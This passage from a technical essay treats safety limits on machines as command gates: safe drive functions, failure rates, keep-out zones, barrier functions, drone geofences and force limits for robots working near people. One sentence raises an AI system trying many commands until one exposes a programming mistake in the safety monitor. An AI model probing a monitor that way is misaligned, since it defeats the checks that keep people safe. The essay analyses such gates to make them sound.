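Take a horizontal axis with an SLS limit $v_{\text{lim}}$ of 0.25 metres per second. A fault makes the drive accelerate it at $a_f = 10$ metres per second squared. The monitoring circuit and the brakes need a reaction time $t_r$ of 12 milliseconds before the axis begins to slow, and it then slows at $b = 5$ metres per second squared. Counting from the moment the axis crosses the limit, its highest speed and the distance it travels before it stops are

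$$v_{\max}=v_{\text{lim}}+a_f t_r, \qquad d=v_{\text{lim}}\,t_r+\tfrac{1}{2}a_f t_r^2+\frac{v_{\max}^2}{2b}.$$

The speed peaks at $0.25 + 10 \times 0.012 = 0.37$ metres per second, almost 50% above the limit. The axis covers 3.7 millimetres during the reaction time and 13.7 while braking, or about 17 millimetres in total.

SLS therefore guarantees that the speed stays within the limit plus an overshoot. An engineer who needs the axis never to exceed 0.25 metres per second would have to set the limit at 0.13, and normal work would have to stay below that speed too. Cutting the reaction time to 4 milliseconds would allow a limit of 0.21. A machine can combine SLS with a gate that refuses every command above 0.25 before the motor acts on it. The gate would have no overshoot, but on its own it would not protect against this fault, in which the command was acceptable and the drive failed to follow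 it.

The overshoot also depends on the load. A motor that can push with at most 500 newtons can accelerate a moving mass of 50 kilograms at 10 metres per second squared. If the moving mass is only 25 kilograms, the same fault accelerates it at 20 metres per second squared, and the speed peaks at 0.49 metres per second. A heavier load reduces the peak but usually takes longer to brake. The engineer has to calculate the peak speed with the lightest load and check the stopping distance across the whole range of loads.

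Response times need care because they may be measured to different events. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Response time for limit violation with active fault response*, a page from another drive manufacturer, gives the time until STO is activated. If excess speed triggers STO directly, this is the sensor's delay plus the system's processing time. If it triggers ramp-monitored SS1, the formula adds the monitoring delay, the speed divided by the deceleration, and allowances for a smooth ramp and for applying a mechanical brake. In the example, with those allowances set to zero, SS1 leads to STO after $12 + 74 = 86$ milliseconds, at which point the axis has stopped. Direct STO is activated after 12 milliseconds, but the axis then coasts. If friction slows it at 0.5 metres per second squared, it travels about 14 centimetres, eight times as far as with SS1.

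A faulty drive may be unable to brake the axis, leaving it to coast, because the same power electronics drive and brake the motor. Werner and colleagues knew of no drive with a second set. They write that because the cause of a fault is often unknown, STO is the only available response in most cases. The stopping distance of 17 millimetres in the example therefore applies only if the fault has left the motor's braking intact or the machine has a separate brake.

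### Failure rates and proofs

The calculation also assumes that the monitoring circuit works. Engineers express its reliability as a rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) and group the rates into *safety integrity levels* (SILs). IEC 61800-5-2 covers levels up to SIL 3. The table shows the ranges given by GAMBICA and what they would mean for 1,000 drives running continuously for a year, or 8.76 million hours.

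| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected failures a year in 1,000 drives |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 9 to 88 |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 0.9 to 9 |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 0.09 to 0.9 |

These figures are not accident rates, because a dangerous failure can happen without harming anyone. IEC counts a failure as dangerous if it puts the machine into a hazardous or potentially hazardous state, or if it makes the safety function less likely to work. For example, a speed monitor can fail in this sense on a motor that never runs too fast.

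Manufacturers calculate the rate from the failure rates of components, the arrangement of the circuit and the share of faults that automatic tests find. Suppose a drive has two independent cut-off paths, each of which fails once in a million hours on average, and a yearly test reveals any failure. The chance that both fail within the same year is $(8{,}760/1{,}000{,}000)^2$, or about 1 in 13,000, which is $9 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour. If 2% of failures disable both paths at once, perhaps because the cabinet overheats, these shared failures add $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, more than twice as much. More frequent tests would reduce only the rate at which both paths fail independently.

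The total of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ lies in the range for SIL 3, but a drive needs more than a low rate to qualify. If a test would interrupt the machine's work, the standard accepts yearly testing of duplicated parts only up to SIL 2. For SIL 3 it requires a test every three months or every day, depending on the design. It also sets rules for the development process, because design errors do not occur at random. A wrongly entered limit is present from the first day, and so is a programming mistake, which is also in every copy of the drive.

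Failure rates also add up across a machine. Werner and colleagues mention machines on which as many as 20 movements could injure a person standing in one place. If each movement had a SIL 3 safety function with a dangerous failure rate of $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, the total would be $4 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, which is only SIL 2. The relevant machinery standard has since been revised to assess the hazard from each part of the machine separately, which makes the requirement easier to meet but does not change the person's total exposure.

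A mathematical proof has no failure rate. Its conclusion always holds if the device model is right and the hardware behaves as modeled. One could prove, for example, that a monitoring program requests a stop for every measured speed above the limit, even for combinations of inputs that no test has tried. Such a proof would address the design errors that a PFH leaves out. It would not cover a broken processor or, as Omohundro observed, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. A gate with fully verified software therefore still has a PFH, which limits how far anyone can rely on its proofs.

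A failure rate describes components that wear out or break regardless of what the sender is trying to do. It can't be used to estimate how soon an AI system that tries many commands might find a sequence that exposes a programming mistake in the monitor.

### Loads that move without the motor

STO guarantees that the motor produces no torque, but the load's motion then depends on inertia, friction and gravity. Suppose a spindle with a moment of inertia of 0.5 kilogram square metres is turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute, or 314 radians per second. If STO removes the motor torque and friction opposes the motion with 2 newton metres, the spindle slows by 4 radians per second every second. It takes about 79 seconds and nearly 2,000 revolutions to stop. A braking torque of 40 newton metres, including friction, would stop it in about 4 seconds. Someone reaching towards the spindle needs a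 guaranteed stopping time, which STO does not provide.

On a vertical axis, the motor may be the only thing holding the load up. With no brake and negligible friction, a load released by STO falls

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 9.81 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.049\ \text{metres}$$

in a tenth of a second, or about 5 centimetres, by which time it is moving at 0.98 metres per second. It passes 0.25 metres per second after only 25 milliseconds. If the drive activated STO because the axis had slightly exceeded a speed limit of 0.25, its response would cause a much larger violation. Friction in the gears and the inertia of the motor make many real axes fall more slowly, and a counterweight may prevent the fall.

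Vertical axes therefore need mechanical brakes, usually spring-loaded ones that close when the power goes off. If such a brake takes 0.1 seconds to close and then slows the load at 5 metres per second squared, the load drops almost 15 centimetres in total. A controlled stop avoids most of this drop because the motor can hold the load until the brake has closed. For this reason, SEW-EURODRIVE's formula for SS1 includes time for the brake to close before STO begins.

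A power cut can prevent this orderly sequence. Some drives power their control electronics from their internal direct-current circuit, which stays charged for a short time and can recover energy from the slowing motor. These drives can often still brake under control. Others power their electronics from the mains or from a separate supply that fails along with the mains. In these drives, the motor loses its torque at once, even if the drive offers SS1, SS2 and SOS. Werner and colleagues note that the machinery standards treat a power cut as an event that designers must plan for, not as a fault.

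Brakes deteriorate as well. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021) explains that the brake inside the motor is usually all that holds a vertical axis at a standstill, and that wear or oil can weaken it until the axis drops. In one common test, the motor pushes against the closed brake. Werner and colleagues recommend applying 1.3 times the load's largest torque, and the brake passes if the axis stays within a set range. A brake can pass this test and still take longer than before to stop a moving load, for example because its lining has hardened. They therefore recommend a second test, at least once a year, in which the brake stops a moving axis and the machine measures the stopping distance.

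How much protection a vertical axis needs depends on where people are. If workers can reach under it only with their arms, and only briefly, DGUV proposes an automatic brake test at least every eight hours or once a shift. If they regularly work underneath it, DGUV proposes a redundant device to catch the load. The drive may behave identically in both cases, and the choice depends on facts about the surroundings that the drive does not measure.

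### What the standard leaves to the machine builder

GAMBICA warns that using a safety-related drive "will not necessarily result in a safe machine". The builder must first assess the risks, decide which safety functions the machine needs, and assign a SIL to each. The builder must then choose a drive, connect it to the sensors and switches that activate its functions, and test the whole arrangement. Fitting a drive can also add hazards, because a faulty drive might run the motor too fast or backwards, whereas a motor connected directly to the mains runs at a fixed speed.

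The IEC standard does not cover most of these tasks. It sets no requirements for the risk analysis of a particular application or, apart from the interface, for the equipment that the motor moves. It also does not cover whether the signals and commands that the drive receives are valid. A drive can therefore comply fully with the standard while carrying out a harmful command that stays within the drive's limits.

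The standard also excludes security, but that may soon change. *Amendment 1* (2026), a draft that IEC circulated for a vote in February 2026, would remove security from the list of exclusions and add a reference to a separate document on how security affects machine safety. National committees had until 22 May to vote. The catalogue entry from the European standards body CENELEC, *EN 61800-5-2:2017/prA1:2026* (2026), lists the amendment as unpublished and gives a forecast publication date of 21 September 2027, so the 2016 edition still applies.

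According to CENELEC, the draft also restricts the use of artificial intelligence and machine learning in safety functions because no proven framework exists for establishing their safety integrity. This applies to the part of the drive that checks the motor and removes its torque. An AI system could still choose the speed commands, but a neural network could not decide whether the motor had exceeded its limit.

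## Keep-out zones and position limits

The simplest position limit applies to a single motor. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety sub-functions according to EN 61800-5-2* describes *Safely Limited Position* (SLP), which keeps a motor shaft between two set positions. If the motor drives a slide along a rail, SLP can keep the slide out of a zone at the end of the rail. Some position sensors only count turns, so after a power cut the slide has to move to a reference point before the limit works again.

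Limits on single joints work badly for an arm. Suppose an arm has two links, each 0.4 metres long, and its shoulder is 0.6 metres from a wall. With its elbow straight, the arm would reach 0.2 metres too far if it pointed directly at the wall, but would stop 0.2 metres short if it pointed 60 degrees away from that direction. An elbow limit must either allow both postures or forbid both. To protect the wall at every shoulder angle, the elbow would have to stay bent by at least 83 degrees, which cuts the arm's reach to 0.6 metres even when it points away from the wall. A gate that calculates where the links are can refuse the first posture and allow the second.

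### From joint angles to swept volumes

The calculation starts with the joint angles. Let $\theta_1$ be the angle between the first link and the line from the shoulder to the wall, and let $\theta_2$ be the angle by which the elbow turns the second link away from the first. The elbow and the tip then reach these distances towards the wall:

$$x_{\text{elbow}} = 0.4\cos\theta_1, \qquad x_{\text{tip}} = 0.4\cos\theta_1 + 0.4\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

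An arm with six joints needs longer formulas, but each joint angle still determines the position of the next link relative to the one before. The gate has to locate every link, because an elbow can hit the edge of a shelf while the gripper passes through the opening.

A guarantee that the arm stays out of a zone has to cover the *swept volume*, which is all the space the arm passes through. Checking only the start and end of a movement can miss a violation. If the straight arm swings from 50 degrees on one side of the line to 50 degrees on the other, its tip reaches 0.51 metres towards the wall at both ends of the swing, but 0.80 metres in the middle. Checking more postures along the way leaves smaller gaps, but the movement between those postures is still unchecked.

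The exact swept volume is expensive to compute, so checkers use a larger shape that certainly contains it. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LARC*, describe a checker that handles an interval of a planned movement in four steps:

1. Put each link, in its posture at the midpoint of the interval, inside a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends).
2. Enlarge the capsule by the furthest that any point on it can travel in half the interval.
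3. Add a clearance margin, which was 10 millimetres in their tests.
4. Test whether the result touches an obstacle.

The enlargement in the second step is

$$b = h\sum_j a_j\,\omega_j,$$

where $h$ is half the length of the interval, $\omega_j$ is the highest speed of joint $j$ during it, and $a_j$ is at least the distance from that joint's axis to the furthest point of the capsule. If nothing touches, the interval passes. Otherwise the checker halves it and tests each half. It rejects the whole movement if any piece still fails after nine halvings.

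Suppose the straight arm fits in one capsule with a radius of 40 millimetres and swings steadily from 90 to 50 degrees in one second, or 0.698 radians per second. At the midpoint, the capsule reaches 0.314 metres towards the wall. Its furthest point is 0.84 metres from the shoulder, so the enlargement is $0.5 \times 0.84 \times 0.698 = 0.293$ metres. With the margin, the total is 0.617 metres, which is beyond the wall, although the capsule stays at least 46 millimetres away from it. Checking each half of the interval separately avoids this false alarm. In the later half, the capsule reaches 0.440 metres at the midpoint and the enlargement is 0.147 metres, so the total with the margin is 0.597 metres and the test passes. The earlier half is further from the wall and passes easily.

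The margin has to cover differences between the arm's calculated and actual positions. An error of 0.1 degrees in the shoulder reading displaces the tip of the outstretched arm by 1.4 millimetres. An arm that follows the whole path 20 milliseconds late stays inside the swept volume, but if only one joint lags by that much, the arm takes a different path. If that joint moves the tip at 0.25 metres per second, the tip can be 5 millimetres from its calculated position. Together, these two errors use up 6.4 of the 10 millimetres.

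Feng and colleagues proved that if a movement passes the check, every link stays further than the margin from the obstacles throughout the movement, provided that the capsules contain the links and the obstacles stay still. They also ran the checker on 160 simulated movements of a six-joint arm and compared its results with those of standard collision software, which examined 158,051 postures. The checker rejected all 21 movements in which the software found collisions. It also rejected 27 of the other 139, including more than a quarter of the movements from an ordinary path planner. Feng and colleagues attribute these 27 rejections to the capsules' bulk and to a formula that assumes all joints move a point in the same direction at full speed.

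A sender could do part of this work and submit the result as a proof. For one movement into a shelf, the checker ran 105 tests to find 53 intervals that all passed. The other 52 tests only showed that longer intervals were too coarse. If the sender supplied the 53 intervals, the gate would have about half as many tests to run. This reduction matters because the checker took a median of 82 milliseconds per movement, which is too long for a gate that has to decide every 10 milliseconds.

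*RAIL* (2024), which adds a safety check to robots that learn from demonstrations, bounds the sine and cosine of each joint angle instead. These bounds become very conservative over a long movement if the calculation ignores when each joint reaches each angle. Suppose the shoulder turns from 0 to 60 degrees while the elbow straightens from 60 to 0 at the same rate. The two angles always add up to 60 degrees, so the tip never reaches more than 0.6 metres towards the wall. If the check treats the angles as two separate ranges, it has to allow for both being zero at once, which would put the tip at 0.8 metres. The Linux verifier rejected the 800-byte program because it had similarly lost the relation between two numbers.

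Some planners limit the probability of collision rather than ruling collisions out. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate the swept volume, widens the safety buffer where the network is uncertain, and limits the probability of collision on each segment of a path. A limit of 1% per segment still allows a collision probability of up to 50% over a path of 50 segments. The per-segment limit also depends on the network estimating its own errors correctly.

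### The stopping condition

A gate that receives one command at a time has to make sure that the arm can still stop before the boundary after carrying it out. Let $d$ be the distance to the zone, $v$ the speed towards it, $a$ the deceleration the brakes can guarantee, and $\tau$ the delay between the reading and the start of braking. If the arm does not speed up during the delay, it covers $v\tau$ in that time. Braking then takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/(2a)$. The arm stops in time if

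$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad v \le a\left(\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - \tau\right).$$

With $d = 0.10$ metres, $a = 5$ metres per second squared and $\tau = 20$ milliseconds, the highest admissible speed is about 0.90 metres per second. A longer delay costs proportionally more speed close to the zone:

| Distance to the zone | Highest speed, 20 ms delay | Highest speed, 100 ms delay |
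|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.90 m/s | 0.62 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.61 m/s | 0.37 m/s |
| 0.01 m | 0.23 m/s | 0.09 m/s |

Suppose the arm has a tool that points at the zone and is 5 centimetres longer than the one in the device model. The gate calculates a distance of 0.10 metres when the true distance is 0.05, and allows a speed of 0.90 metres per second. The arm brakes as predicted and stops with the modelled tip on the boundary and the real tip 5 centimetres inside the zone. Touching a fixed point with each new tool before starting work would expose the error, because the arm would make contact 5 centimetres early.

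### Invariant sets and barrier functions

The combinations of distance and speed that satisfy the stopping condition are an example of the set $K$ defined earlier, the states from which a device can still stop safely. Control engineers call such a set *controlled invariant*, because some available command, in this case braking, always keeps the device within it. *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020) applies the same reasoning to whole movements of a robot arm. Each safe plan includes a braking manoeuvre, and if the planner doesn't find a new safe plan in time, the arm brakes as the previous plan specified. An arm that starts collision-free therefore stays collision-free, as long as the model is right.

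A *control barrier function* describes such a set with a single number $h(x)$, which is positive or zero for states inside the set and negative for states outside. The gate passes a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Deep inside the set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the edge it is zero and may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, $h$ at time $t$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never becomes negative.

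For the arm approaching a zone, leaving out the delay, a suitable function is $h = d - v^2/(2a)$, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Let the command set the acceleration $u$ towards the zone, so that braking is negative and full braking is $-a$. The distance shrinks at the rate $v$, which gives $\dot h = -v - vu/a$, and the inequality becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

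Suppose an arm approaches the zone at 0.5 metres per second, with $a = 5$ metres per second squared and $\alpha = 10$ per second. At 0.10 metres from the zone, $h$ is 0.075 and the arm may still accelerate at up to 2.5 metres per second squared. At 0.05 metres, it must brake at 2.5 or more, and at 0.025 metres it must brake at the full 5. Full braking satisfies the inequality everywhere in the set, so the gate always has an admissible command available. A digital gate checks commands only every few milliseconds, so it needs a small extra margin for the time between checks.

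A designer who leaves the braking limit out of $h$ loses this assurance. With $h = d$, the inequality reduces to $v \le \alpha d$, which makes the arm slow down as it approaches the zone but still allows 2 metres per second at a distance of 0.20 metres. To keep satisfying the rule from there, the arm would have to decelerate at $\alpha v = 20$ metres per second squared, four times the brakes' maximum. No admissible command is left, even though the gate has approved every command so far. Even with full braking, the arm enters the zone at 1.4 metres per second. Reducing $\alpha$ to 2.5 would remove the problem for speeds up to 2 metres per second, but would limit the arm to 0.5 metres per second at a distance where it could safely move at 1.3 metres per second.

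Braking that is weaker than modelled has a similar effect. If a heavy load cuts the deceleration from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the arm moving at 0.90 metres per second a tenth of a metre from the zone stops about 2 centimetres inside it.

A device that cannot stop needs a fallback manoeuvre that it can sustain. A fixed-wing drone flying at 20 metres per second and banking at 30 degrees turns in a circle about 141 metres across, so it can stay out of a zone indefinitely if that circle fits into the permitted airspace. It cannot turn round at that speed and bank angle in a dead-end corridor 100 metres wide. The gate would have to refuse the command that takes the drone into the corridor, long before it nears the far end.

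### Zones fixed to the device, the room or a moving object

These calculations all assume the zone's position is known. If the zone is part of the device, such as the arm's base, it never moves relative to the first joint. The joint angles and device model are then enough to determine whether a link will enter it, so the property can be checked locally.

To check a zone fixed to the room, the gate also needs the positions of the zone and the device. For an arm bolted to the floor, an engineer can measure both once and enter the result in the device model. The gate can then treat the zone as if it were part of the arm, but only while the measurement remains correct. If a technician remounts the base and turns it by 1 degree, a point 1 metre away shifts by 17 millimetres relative to the arm, more than the 10-millimetre margin in the tests by Feng and colleagues.

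An arm on a moving base needs continually updated measurements, because its joint sensors show only how fast the tip moves relative to the base. If that speed is 0.25 metres per second and the base drives the same way at 1 metre per second, the tip crosses the room at 1.25 metres per second. The error in stopping distance is even larger. With a delay of 20 milliseconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the arm stops within about 11 millimetres relative to its base. If the base has the same delay but can slow at only 1 metre per second squared, it rolls on for 520 millimetres and carries the arm with it.

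The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, addresses the speed problem. According to *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025), manufacturers must now tell the companies installing their robots how to make the speed limit apply when the whole base is moving. Nelson Shea, who led work on robot safety standards and is responsible for compliance at the manufacturer Universal Robots, calls the requirement a "head scratcher", though certainly achievable. A gate that also reads the speed of the base can add the two motions, so speed in the room becomes a local property of the arm and base together, as long as the wheels don't slip. Position is harder because errors accumulate. If the wheel measurements are 1% off, the calculated position can be half a metre out after 50 metres, so the gate needs an outside reference to correct it.

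A zone around a person moves in ways that no reading of the device reveals, so keeping out of it is not a local property. The stopping condition can still cover a moving object if the gate has a measured distance $d$ and an upper limit $w$ on the object's speed. The arm takes $\tau + v/a$ seconds to stop, and the object can come closer by $w$ times that, so the condition becomes

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(\tau + \frac{v}{a}\right) \le d.$$

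When a person is walking at 1.6 metres per second, an arm 0.10 metres away can move at only 0.19 metres per second instead of 0.90. To keep moving at 0.90, the arm needs to be about 0.42 metres away. The person can still walk into the arm after it has stopped. *Real-Time Sampling-Based Safe Motion Planning for Robotic Manipulators in Dynamic Environments* (2025) accepts such contact and requires only that the robot never touch an obstacle while the robot is moving. Predicting where the person is going could permit higher speeds, but the gate would then depend on the prediction as well as the sensor.

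### Drone geofences

Drones are the largest practical trial of zones fixed to the earth. A *geofence* compares the drone's position, usually from satellite signals, with a map of restricted areas. Both inputs come from outside the drone. The map may be out of date, and an attacker can imitate the satellite signals.

The drone manufacturer DJI introduced its geofencing system, GEO, in 2013, when formal rules were sparse. Its strictest zones, around places such as airports, prevented a drone from taking off. In January 2025, DJI (2025) replaced these zones in the United States with warnings in the pilot's app, based on maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It had begun similar changes in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier. On 17 November 2025, DJI announced that it would turn all its remaining no-fly zones worldwide into warning zones and retire its service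 for unlocking them in early 2026. According to DroneDJ (2025), a trade news site, this meant that drones would no longer be blocked from taking off in such places.

DJI had drawn its airport zones from an international template that did not always match the FAA's data, so pilots could not be sure where they were allowed to fly. Pilots could also get automated FAA approval within moments, but then had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request by hand. Even emergency services faced this delay. With a perfect map and an exact position, the drone would still have refused these lawful flights, because their legality also depended on an FAA approval that the geofence did not receive.

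DJI argued that regulators hold the operator responsible and had never made geofencing compulsory. It also reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the change there, but gave no figures. A warning system can use the same calculation as a geofence that blocks flights, and differs only in what happens afterwards. It relies on the pilot to read the warning and turn back. If an AI system is flying the drone, the warning has no effect unless the software responds to it.

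Regulators have since moved towards defining zones more precisely, but they do not yet require drones to stay out of them automatically. According to sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026), the FAA has proposed restricted volumes over critical sites, generally from the ground up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) and within the site's property lines. The article compares them to a "virtual no trespassing sign". In its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), the European Commission promises better digital maps of restricted areas and an assessment of the technical conditions for future geofencing functions that could stop drones from entering sensitive areas by accident. It also promises non-binding guidelines on making critical infrastructure more resilient, which will cover geofencing. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN published a standard on *geo-awareness*,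 the function that alerts pilots to restricted areas, in its *Aerospace series* (2026).

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also revising its drone rules. DroneXL (2026), another trade site, reported that the agency's June draft would stop drones that broadcast their identity from taking off until someone enters a valid operator registration number. The first changes could apply from mid-2028, and the full framework not before 2031.

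EASA's proposals also include a position limit that needs no map. *Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026), an article on the French site Helicomicro, describes the version published on 18 September. Manufacturers of most classes of small drone could comply by limiting the height to 120 metres above the take-off point, with a tolerance of 15 metres, or by letting the pilot select the limit. A drone can check its height above the take-off point with a pressure sensor and a stored reading from the ground, if the weather doesn't change much during the flight. This check doesn't measure the drone's height above the ground below it, so a drone that takes off from a hilltop and flies over a valley 80 metres lower can be 200 metres above the valley floor without exceeding the 120-metre limit.

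## Limits on force and energy, and when a contact injures

A keep-out zone treats every contact as a violation, but a robot that works at the same bench as people will sometimes touch them. A gate can also limit how hard an arm pushes and how much energy it carries into a collision, and it can check both from the device model and the joint readings. It is harder to establish whether a contact within those limits will hurt someone, because that depends on which part of the body is touched, whether the person can move away, and how sharp the tool is.

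### From motor torque to contact force

A joint that applies a torque $\tau$ presses on an object with a force of

$$F = \frac{\tau}{r},$$

where $r$ is the distance from the joint's axis to the line along which the force acts. With a torque of 20 newton metres, the force is 40 newtons at 0.5 metres from the axis and 200 newtons at 0.1 metres. A torque limit therefore becomes a force limit only if the gate knows where on the arm the contact will happen, or assumes the worst place.

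When several joints work together, the levers change with the arm's posture. For a stationary arm, leaving aside the torque that holds up its own weight, the relation is

$$\tau = J(q)^{\top} F.$$

Here $q$ is the list of joint angles. The Jacobian matrix $J(q)$ converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point, and its transpose converts a contact force into the joint torques that produce it. For example, suppose the tip of an arm with two 0.4-metre links pushes straight away from the shoulder. If the elbow is bent by 90 degrees, the line of force passes 0.28 metres from the elbow, and an elbow torque of 20 newton metres produces 71 newtons at the tip. If the elbow is bent by only 10 degrees, that distance is 0.035 metres and the same torque produces 574 newtons. Once the arm is straight, the torque limit no longer limits the force. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for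 robots that share a workspace with people, advises avoiding contact in such postures, as Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in their paper *ISO/TS 15066*.

"The tip presses with at most 100 newtons" is therefore a local property, but the calculation covers only steady pushing. A moving arm that hits something keeps pressing until it loses its momentum, even if its motors have cut out. To limit the force of a collision, the gate has to limit the arm's energy.

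### Spending from an energy budget

The kinetic energy of an arm is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\dot q^{\top} M(q)\,\dot q,$$

where $\dot q$ is the list of joint speeds and $M(q)$ is the inertia matrix, which describes how the arm's mass resists motion in a given posture. The joints report their own angles and speeds, and the device model supplies the matrix, so a limit on $H$ is local too. It is only as good as the recorded masses. If the gripper has picked up a 3-kilogram casting that the model leaves out, an arm that would otherwise strike like a 10-kilogram object carries 30% more energy than the gate calculates.

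*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) avoids the inertia matrix by tracking the energy the controller puts into the arm. The controller has an *energy tank*, a number that records how much energy it may still add. In every control cycle, it multiplies the requested force by the arm's speed and the length of the cycle to get the energy the force would add. If the tank holds enough, the controller applies the force and deducts that energy. Otherwise it scales the force down, to zero if necessary. When the force slows the arm, the controller adds the energy removed from the arm back to the tank.

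For example, a force of 50 newtons on an arm moving at 0.2 metres per second adds 0.01 joules in a millisecond. If only 0.005 joules are left, the controller halves the force.

The proof that this works is short. In free motion, all the energy that leaves the tank goes into the arm, so the sum of the tank level $T$ and the kinetic energy $H$ stays constant. If the controller starts with $T(0) = \bar H - H(0)$ and never lets the tank go below empty, then

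$$H(t) = H(0) + T(0) - T(t) \le \bar H.$$

The running total takes the place of the unknown masses. The controller needs a memory for it, although the limit it enforces is local.

The argument fails if the arm gains energy from outside the tank, as when someone pushes it along its path. Benzi and colleagues therefore include a damper that removes the excess when it would break the limit. The size of the budget also matters. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that engineers often use tanks to prove that a robot remains stable in contact with its environment, and that this proof holds for any finite budget. If the budget is very large, the controller never has to intervene, and the arm can still release a dangerous amount of energy in a short time.

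### Two masses and a spring

To choose a budget that protects people, an engineer needs to know how much energy a body part can safely absorb. ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. A robot of mass $m_R$ moves at speed $v$ towards a resting body part of mass $m_H$, and the tissue at the point of contact acts as a spring of stiffness $k$.

After they touch, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed $v_*$. The spring is then at its shortest and the force at its highest. Momentum is conserved, so

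$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\,v.$$

The kinetic energy lost up to that moment is in the spring:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m_R v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R+m_H)v_*^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}.$$

The quantity $\mu$ is called the reduced mass. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ stores an energy of $U = F^2/(2k)$. If the force must not exceed $F_{\max}$, the stored energy must not exceed $F_{\max}^2/(2k)$, which gives the highest permitted speed:

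$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

Benzi and colleagues call this limit too cautious, partly because ISO/TS 15066 derives it by assuming the two bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reach the same formula without that assumption. Any rebound happens after the force peaks, so it can't change the peak.

### A free hand and a clamped hand

The ISO/TS 15066 table gives the hand a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 0.6 kilograms (reproduced in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*). The specification allows twice the force in a brief impact, so the limit for the back of the hand is 280 newtons in the first half second and 140 newtons after that (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins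 on Collision Forces*).

Suppose the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms and the hand's is 0.6 kilograms. If the hand can move away, the reduced mass is $10 \times 0.6/10.6 = 0.566$ kilograms. If the hand is clamped against a table, it behaves as though its mass were infinite, so the reduced mass is the robot's full 10 kilograms.

| | Hand free to move | Hand clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced mass | 0.566 kg | 10 kg |
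| Highest permitted speed | 1.36 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Robot's kinetic energy at that speed | 9.2 J | 0.52 J |
| Energy stored in the hand at the peak | 0.52 J | 0.52 J |
| Peak force | 280 N | 280 N |

The force limit is the same in both columns, but the permitted speeds differ by a factor of four and the robot's energies by a factor of almost 18. By the same model, a robot approaching at 1.36 metres per second would press with about 1,180 newtons on a hand resting on a table. A hand that is free at first contact could also become clamped. When the force peaks, the robot is pushing the hand along at 1.28 metres per second, so a wall just behind the hand would clamp it at four times the speed permitted for a clamped hand.

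After the first half second, the remaining force comes mainly from the motors, and it again depends on the lever arm. A joint torque of 20 newton metres presses on a trapped hand with 40 newtons if the hand is 0.5 metres from the joint's axis, but with 200 newtons, above the limit of 140, if the hand is 0.1 metres away.

For clamped contacts, ISO/TS 15066 only applies the lower force limit and does not put an infinite mass into its formula, as Zanella and colleagues note. This would permit the 10-kilogram robot to move at 0.68 metres per second. At that speed, the model predicts a force of 588 newtons on a hand fixed in place, more than four times the limit.

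### How well the model predicts the force

The mass $m_R$ is not the weight of the robot. If a single joint swings a link with moment of inertia $I$, a point at distance $r$ from the axis strikes like an object of mass $I/r^2$. A link with 0.9 kilogram square metres strikes like 2.5 kilograms at 0.6 metres from the joint and like 10 kilograms at 0.3 metres. For an arm with several joints, this *effective mass* in the direction of a unit vector $n$ is

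$$m_R = \left(n^{\top} J(q)\,M(q)^{-1} J(q)^{\top} n\right)^{-1}.$$

ISO/TS 15066 instead permits a fixed estimate, the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. For a Franka Emika arm, this estimate is 5.5 kilograms, while the formula gave 2.9 kilograms in the posture that Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues examined. The fixed estimate is usually more conservative, but Zanella and colleagues warn that it is too low in some postures, which makes the resulting speed limit too high.

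Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues compared the model with measured forces on four commercial arms. They first showed how much the permitted speed depends on reading the specification correctly. Many robots pull back as soon as they detect a collision, so a hand may be trapped only for a moment. The specification's definitions allow an engineer to treat this as either free or clamped contact. Treating it as free permits 1.25 to 1.29 metres per second, depending on the arm, while treating it as clamped permits 0.28 to 0.40. The team did not test the higher speeds for a trapped hand because it expected forces beyond the 500 newtons its measuring device could take.

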